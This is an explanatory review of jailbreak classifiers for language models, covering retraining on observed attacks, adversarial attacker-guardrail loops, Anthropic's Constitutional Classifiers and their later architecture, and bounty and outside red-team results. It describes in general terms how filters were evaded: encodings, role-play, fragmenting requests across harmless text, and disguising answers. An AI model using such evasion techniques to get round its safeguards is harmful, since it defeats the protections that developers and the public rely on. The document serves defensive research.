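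Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules for each jailbreak. With one example of each strategy, these rules cut attack success more than fifteenfold on the same strategies, but they did much worse than the fine-tuned filter on altered versions. An attacker can easily avoid a rule that matches known wording by rewording the attack.

The fine-tuned filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, so it had not just become more likely to block everything. But the harmless prompts used in training and testing all came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues accept that part of this result may come from fitting the filter to that collection. Refusals could rise more for users who write different kinds of prompts.

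The main limit is that the altered attacks, though held out from training, were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the retrained filter. When Meng and colleagues trained a new evader against their retrained detector of AI-written text, evasion rose sharply again. Peng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who know about the method to future research. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

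The method also depends on the developer discovering a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. Discovering it afterward may be good enough when misuse takes many exchanges, but is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

### Keeping a filter current

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

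They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels for the new prompts. Over the whole period it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was never retrained. Human labels gave no better result. Jailbreaks that the detector misses go into the next training set as harmless, like the mislabelled malware in Košťál and Jureček's study, but the method still worked because the attacks changed slowly and the first detector was already accurate. When the initial training data covered only one week, the detector trained on its own labels caught 97.3% at a 0.3% false positive rate, while human labels kept detection at 99.8%.

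The slow change is partly due to how the collection was made. Piet and colleagues built about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining only 76 distinct texts with different harmful requests, so a detector retrained each week would often have been trained on the same text already. On two kinds of automated attack missing from the collection, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. The study also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

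Piet and colleagues propose a separate monitor for unfamiliar attacks, which tests what a prompt does. If a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request with ten others and checks whether a model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two kinds of attack, respectively. It is slower and less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so its best use may be to find new examples for retraining.

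Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the discovery step by flagging prompts that look unlike the training data. In their tests, Llama Guard, a fixed filter, caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts in three jailbreak styles. Their filter fine-tunes itself on the prompts it flags. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack, and its median F1 score on ordinary prompts was still 85% afterwards.

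Unusual form is an unreliable signal, however, because some harmful prompts look normal. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, ran AdaptiveGuard on misinformation about territorial disputes. It detected nothing unusual, never started an update, and had an F1 score of 18.8%.

Ming and colleagues describe a filter that the security company Sangfor retrains while customers are using it. Staff confirm that a threat has got through and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write around 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts of the same kind. The system keeps every prompt the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and some of the easy ones. It trains a new filter from the base model on everything kept from this and earlier rounds. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff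 did the work by hand.

The table covers six threats in the order Sangfor dealt with them. The figures are F1 scores on test sets drawn mainly from real traffic.

| Threat | Just before its round | Just after | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak style | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Territorial misinformation | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
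| Help with gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Second jailbreak style | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Third jailbreak style | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The filter still performed almost as well on threats from earlier rounds, but training on one threat did little to improve its performance on the next. In the five rounds before it was trained on the third jailbreak style, its score on that style rose only from 58.0% to 68.7%, even though two of those rounds covered other jailbreak styles. Training transferred much better within a style, and the final filter scored between 92.4% and 97.1% on attacks rebuilt from published research on the same three styles.

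False positives fell too. The original filter flagged 67% of harmless prompts written in the second jailbreak style, apparently treating the style as a sign of harm. After training on harmless prompts in that style, the filter flagged 1.7% of them and still caught 98% of the harmful ones.

Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without passing them to staff. It failed twice on the fifteenth, an attack in a language for which the generating models wrote poor training data. Ming and colleagues tested only single requests or single exchanges, so their results don't cover attacks spread over a longer conversation. They also don't report whether attackers returned with new versions designed to beat the updated filter.

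### When the attacker is updated too

In *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker searches for prompts that fool the current filter, the filter trains on them, and the attacker searches again with a larger collection of strategies. This is much closer to adversarial training than learning from a fixed batch is. The attacker also disguises harmless prompts so that the filter doesn't learn to treat every disguise as a sign of harm.

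The final filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks and passed nearly all prompts on standard benchmarks of harmless prompts. But training against one evolving attacker may not protect against another. Two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, each trained language models against its own attacker, and Qi and colleagues' attacker still succeeded more than 92% of the time against each of the released models.

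*FORK* (November 2026) tracks a similar contest in which the attacker and the guardrail are each updated four times. The attacker has five attempts at each task and learns from the refusals. Its success rate, averaged over all versions of the attacker, fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and 32.7% after the second. The share of ordinary tasks completed stayed between 81.5% and 85.6%, so the guardrail did not improve by blocking more of everything.

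Each update to the attacker then raised its success rate slightly, from 35.9% to 37.5% against one version of the guardrail, from 31.2% to 35.9% against the next, and from 37.5% to 39.1% against the one after that. The experiment used only 65 tasks, the same ones used in training, so each gain amounts to between one and three extra successes. The guardrail's third update shows no benefit against the attacker it had just faced, which succeeded 35.9% of the time before the update and 37.5% after it.

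## Jailbreak classifiers trained on synthetic data before deployment

A filter that learns from successful jailbreaks cannot be trained until some have succeeded. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted a filter that would work from the day of release, so its researchers generated the training data from written rules instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

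The classifiers target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in one field. A non-expert trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so an attack that works only occasionally is of limited use. The researchers had also tried the more common remedy of fine-tuning the language model itself to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but what the model learned did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

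### From written rules to training examples

The rules, called a constitution, list kinds of content in plain language. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or spreading the most dangerous chemicals, and allows school chemistry and advice on household products. It also allows many harmful requests from other fields, such as how to counterfeit money, because this classifier is meant only to block help with chemical weapons.

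A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model filters out any refusals. Programs then create more examples by translating or paraphrasing the existing ones, changing their standing instructions, or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. For an early prototype, the team added automated red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), in which a model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks. The training set also includes harmless requests and answers from contractors.

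This method has no step that searches for the classifier's current errors, so it is neither adversarial training nor adversarial retraining. The developers did update the classifiers when they noticed a weakness.

The team fine-tuned two language models on these data. The input classifier reads the user's request and also blocks requests that try to set up a code for the answer. The output classifier reads only the answer.

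### A score after every token

Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would either delay the answer or let harmful text through. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier therefore estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

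Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores after four tokens are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. The system stops at the second token, and the lower scores that would have followed make no difference. To match this, training should judge the classifier by its highest score so far, which here runs 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6. But then only the highest-scoring token contributes to each correction of the weights, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues start with the plain scores and change over gradually:

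$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\,\max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s).$$

Here $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score after token $t$, $\sigma$ converts it to a probability, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The loss for an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 if the whole answer is harmful, 0 if not) is

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{next}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,p_t),$$

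where BCE, binary cross-entropy, penalises probabilities far from the label. The term $L_{\text{next}}$ keeps the model in practice at predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting.

A filter can flag an answer correctly but too late. The team checked for this in 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, 96.7% of which the later version of the system blocked. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the answer already contained harmful information when the output classifier cut it short.

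### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic first tested the method on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, and about 183 actively took part. Each received ten forbidden questions. An automated grader compared the answers they obtained with those of a model without safeguards, and counted an answer if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score for detail.

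The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at half detail, but none answered more than five in full detail. One report seemed to succeed completely, but the team traced its apparent success to a software fault that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

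The grader was easier to fool than the classifiers. Many of the highest-scoring reports contained questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, or very long answers that earned points through length alone. The partial successes were therefore probably less dangerous than they look.

The prototype's major weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. But it blocked more attacks than random refusals at the same rate would have. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the safety-trained model without classifiers. Random refusals would have lowered this to about 8%, while the input classifier alone lowered it to 2% and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%.

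Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why partial answers might help an attacker much less. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, and a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, while half the detail gives 50%. The best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions over all reports combined. If such an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, the chance per step is

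$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.50=0.77.$$

The chance of completing all 50 steps is then about two in a million, compared with 7.7% for someone using an unguarded model. But this assumes that each step is a single independent try. A real attacker could ask again after a failure or find the missing step elsewhere, so Willison's objection still applies to short processes and to attackers who already know most of what they need.

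### A version fit for ordinary users

To reduce refusals, the team wrote a longer list of allowed content, generated more data with more transformations, and reset the thresholds. It also used a smaller model for the classifiers. The evaluation of this later version covered only chemical weapons. Programs generated the attacks by combining published jailbreaks, techniques from internal testing, and transformations such as translation and ciphers. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used techniques absent from the training data, including some designed to get past classifiers.

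Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing the work, reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of held-out jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about twenty times as many for each success.

These attacks came from a fixed collection, and nobody adapted them to the finished system. The team also chose the two classifiers' thresholds to give the best detection on its jailbreak dataset, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the classifiers' training transfers to other known techniques, but weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who studies the system.

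The classifiers had little effect on ordinary users. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is within the range of chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They affected chemists more. In real conversations about chemistry, the unguarded model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On a set of very hard chemistry questions written for experts, they blocked 26%. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small models aren't good enough at advanced chemistry to identify what is dangerous.

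### What the generated data contributed

Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers on different data and measured how many attacks each version caught at a fixed false positive rate. More training data helped substantially. In an experiment with a quarter of the usual data, using more kinds of transformation generally helped too, so variety helps independently of the amount of data. Peng and colleagues had found the same with variants of observed jailbreaks.

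The examples of allowed content mattered as much as the attacks. When the team left out the harmless examples generated from the constitution, robustness dropped by more than 40%, even though the contractors' harmless texts were still in the training set. Harmless examples help a filter catch attacks because a classifier that can't separate school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. Removing any one of the three groups of allowed content (harmless chemistry, harm unrelated to chemistry, and everything else) also made the classifiers worse.

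Machine-made attacks were less dependable. Data from automated red teaming had improved the prototype, but the team dropped it from the later version because the supposedly harmless examples were so close to forbidden content that they made the boundary between the two unclear. Sharma and colleagues advise checking that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from an unguarded model before training on it.

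Starting from a language model without safety training also helped. Safety training gives a model its own broad idea of harm, which probably conflicts with a rule that forbids only chemical weapons.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released classifier, uses a similar method. Its developers finalize the constitution before generating any data, and each rule names both the harm to block and the legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism or support for victims.

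### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chats.

No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be universal and another borderline. The successful methods included encodings, role-play and substitute words for dangerous terms, none of which was new. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

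Anthropic points out that real attackers would have a harder time. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try it out. The classifiers also stayed the same all week, while a provider could investigate users who keep triggering them and retrain after a successful attack. Still, the challenge gave reason to doubt that other versions would match the prototype's record, because testers spent a similar number of hours on each version and this time one found a universal jailbreak.

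### Thirteen serious failures

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported much longer testing of the original design. They had rebuilt it with separate input and output classifiers, trained on synthetic data in the same way, and set the thresholds for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, which made it much more permissive than the prototype. Paid testers again tried to get answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a serious failure of the system if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

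The testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. Four of the attacks drew answers to all eight questions, and the testers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Contractors with a rewriting tool needed only 26 minutes to get past Redwood Research's injury filter, but a determined attacker could easily spend 27 hours.

The attacks exploited two gaps in the architecture. Some scattered fragments of a harmful request through a long harmless text, so the input classifier did not detect it. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only when read with the request, which the output classifier did not receive.

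Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% under two attacks of this type. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

### A new architecture with much the same data

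The team responded by changing what input the classifiers receive and when they run. It kept the same method of generating data and describes better training data as future work.

An exchange classifier replaces the separate input and output classifiers. It reads the answer together with the request, so disguising the answer in a way that depends on the request no longer hides its content. The team did not train a new model, because the existing input classifier worked well when given both texts. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers.

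The next design uses a cascade to save computation. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the small classifier only leads to a second check, so the team could set it to flag exchanges on weak evidence.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. The probe's score after token $t$ is averaged over the last 16 tokens to give $\bar z_t$, so one odd token can't stop an answer. Training then weights the loss at each token by

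$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. This fixes a problem with labelling whole exchanges. Two answers may open with the same harmless sentence and differ only later, when one becomes harmful. Equal weights would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared sentence, because it appears once with each label. With the weights above, a low score there costs almost nothing, while a confident false alarm anywhere costs a lot.

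If the probe flags an exchange, an external classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Their errors are more independent than those of two external classifiers, even though the probe and classifier were trained on data from the same distribution. The probe needed only about a quarter of the training set, and more examples did not improve it.

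| Design | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

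The saving in computation is the clearest gain. The 0.05% flag rate, measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also very low. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from the original paper, but that figure was the difference between two rates in a small sample. Their rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073%, so the architecture accounts for a much smaller improvement than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

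There is less evidence on robustness. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak. If the failure rate had stayed at 13 in 695,000 queries, they would have found about 3.7 failures on average in the same number of queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 serious failures, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so some improvement is likely. But these figures are not enough to rank the newer designs, and the guarded model, the rewards and half of the questions changed over the course of testing. The one successful attack on the final design took 30 hours to develop, only slightly more than the average for the four universal attacks on the old design.

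The paid testers found no jailbreak that got the two-stage cascade to answer all the bounty programme's questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. A footnote reports that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Better-equipped attackers may therefore succeed where a bounty's participants, working for the money on offer, found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a similar expert attack on the final design.

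They also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular testing by human attackers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a way to make such testing continuous. Outsiders attack a guarded AI agent for four days, and the developers spend the next three retraining on the attacks that worked. An attack is used to train the input filter if the classifier could have recognised the request as harmful, and the output filter if only the answer revealed the harm.

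### Outside tests of deployed classifiers in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was using classifiers against chemical and biological misuse on all its recent frontier models. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, added broader classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. When one of these fires, an older and less capable model answers instead. A false alarm therefore gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than none, so the developer can accept more false alarms. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that under 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards. That figure counts sessions and includes justified blocks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries above, but the new filters clearly intervened far more often.

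Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic says governments, outside firms and internal teams attacked them for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the cybersecurity news site SC Media reported that the UK AI Security Institute had, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two days, the institute had extended the attack to tasks in which the model uses tools over several steps, though not to complete long tasks. The institute cautioned that it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new setting, so these times don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other systems.

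Attacks by the public are harder to judge. Days after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker under the name Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what looked like successful extractions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

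Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure measures accuracy against the attack the classifier was trained on. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

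The biology classifier shows how written rules make a filter easier to revise. At launch, it blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, used it to update the training data, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no attack success rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made the classifier less robust.

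Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, and it reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The second result is a narrower assurance than finding no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's proposed severity scale rates a jailbreak by how much it helps experts, how many tasks it covers, and how easily others could use or discover it. A broad jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, so it could initially rate below critical.

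Alongside the classifiers, Anthropic runs a check after each response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this check, in which the model itself judges whether the conversation was harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high priority. These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both miss. But since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.
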